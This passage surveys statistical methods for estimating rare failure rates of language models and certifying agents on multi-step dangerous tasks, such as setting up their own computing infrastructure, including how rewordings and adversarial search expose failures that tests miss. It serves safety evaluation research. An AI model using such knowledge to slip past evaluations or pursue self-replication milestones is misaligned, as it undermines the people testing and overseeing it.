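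The fitted normal distribution is also a weak point. In a test on random typing errors, the method estimated that a language model would be robust 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. This error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as $10^{-9}$. Levy and Perl didn't certify a real braking system, and their certificate wouldn't cover malicious attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Their case for setting the threshold publicly and in advance isn't affected by these limitations, and a regulator could set one that way using a better bound.

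### Estimating what the sample doesn't contain

Ordinary sampling would take too many runs to measure such low rates, so some researchers use information from inside the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a problem small enough to check. They gave three small language models random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish word fragments, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion strings of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

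One approach was importance sampling, which draws strings from a different distribution where the rare token comes up more often, and corrects for this with weights. If a string is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the token's probability without finding any string that produces it. Its best version splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

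Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

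Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. They also found that extrapolation tends to overestimate probabilities because the two parts of the internal state are uncorrelated but not independent.

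Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event through a series of more likely ones, just as six successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each produce a one-in-a-million event. Their method requires a good model of how the internal states are distributed. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the older extrapolation method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A cautious safety tester might prefer that tendency, but it does not guarantee that the estimate is an upper bound.

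### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

These experiments concern single tokens and random strings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies realistic prompts and larger models. It gives each prompt a risk, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have a risk of one in 10,000 even if the model refuses every time in a short test.

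Their method forecasts the highest risk among many prompts from the highest risks among a few. If $Q(n)$ is the risk that about one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-c},$$

and choose $A$ and $c$ to fit the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000.

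Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

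The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the pattern among the ten riskiest test prompts continues far beyond them. Its forecasts have no confidence limits.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

A forecast of this kind needs each prompt's risk, which takes many answers to measure when it is low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that sampling one answer per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

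To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they use importance sampling on the answers. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimate is then $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the copy produces about 250 harmful answers to average over, while the original would have a 5% chance of producing any.

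The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge whose false alarms don't outnumber the rare failures being measured. The copy must also produce every kind of harmful answer that the original does. If it almost never produces one kind, most runs will miss that kind and the estimate will be too low.

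Even an accurate risk estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

They also used the estimated risks in 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the reworded requests at random, so both groups could contain rewordings of the same request. The test therefore doesn't show that the predictions would hold for new subjects.

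### A floor under the failure rate

A tester who already knows some harmful answers can set a lower limit on the failure rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the fact that a language model assigns an exact probability to any answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model can give only one answer at a time, so the probabilities of different answers add up:

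$$\sum_{\text{known harmful } y} P(y) \;\le\; P(\text{harmful answer}).$$

If three known harmful answers to a prompt have probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in ten million, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 7 in ten million. Any harmful answers the tester doesn't know about can only raise it. Unlike a confidence limit, this lower bound can't be made wrong by an unlucky sample.

In one experiment, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2% for the risk. With the same amount of computing, adding up the probabilities of known harmful answers showed that the risk was at least 4 in ten million. The true risk could be anywhere between those figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A lower limit can prove that a model misses a safety target but not that it meets one, because the tester may know few of the harmful answers. The limit also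 depends on what counts as harmful, which in this experiment was any answer containing one of three listed phrases.

### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones and ran agents ten times from a prepared starting point at each milestone. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all 40 attempts.

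*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) works out what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. It calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. That number depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$ at every milestone. It fails all 40 test attempts with probability $(1-p)^{40}$, and at 97.5% confidence this rules out any $p$ above

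$$1 - 0.025^{1/40} = 8.8\%.$$

The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most $0.088^4$, or about 6 in 100,000. If the probabilities are unequal but fit the record equally well, the figure is lower.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can finish only with four successes in a row. In $B$ attempts, such a run can start in $B-3$ places, so the chance of finishing is at most

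$$(B-3) \times 0.088^4.$$

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer raises the number to 185.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. With $p = 8.8\%$, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same 40 failures certify only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, an agent with this success rate would finish the task more than 99.9% of the time. If the agent saves progress only at the halfway point, the general formula of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues certifies 20 attempts.

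The amount of testing required differs even more for long campaigns. Certifying that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task in a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test attempts if every failure resets the agent, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

These certificates assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They also assume that its chance of success at a milestone is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the second assumption, and so would a cause shared by all the attempts. Suppose the agent is given a tool 8.8% of the time that makes every attempt succeed, and otherwise it always fails. A fresh attempt at any single milestone succeeds 8.8% of the time, as in the calculation, but the agent finishes the task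 in four attempts 8.8% of the time instead of the calculated 0.006%.

### When someone chooses the prompt

A model that passes a test of 3 million sampled prompts without failing could still fail on one prompt in a million, and someone may search for those failures deliberately. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt, which makes up a billionth of the test distribution, and never fails on any other. Even a very large test would probably miss that prompt, but anyone who finds it can make the model fail every time and can share it with others. This is an adversarial distribution shift in which one prompt becomes up to a billion times as common, and the upper bound on the failure rate grows by the same factor.

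Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate on a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. If the model is deterministic and its failure rate is provably lower than the probability of the rarest input, then no input makes it fail. That would be a worst-case guarantee, but it involves extremely small probabilities. If 20-token strings are drawn uniformly from the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, each string has a probability of about $10^{-94}$. The rarest outputs in their experiments had probabilities of about $10^{-9}$.

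Developers can also have skilled attackers search for failures before release. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attack then favours safety by a factor of 9, about as strongly as 4,400 sampled prompts without a failure favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If the attackers would break both models 90% of the time, a failed attack is no evidence either way.

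To use this calculation, a developer has to know how often the attack succeeds against unsafe models. The developer can estimate this rate from past models for existing attacks, but not for attacks invented after the release.
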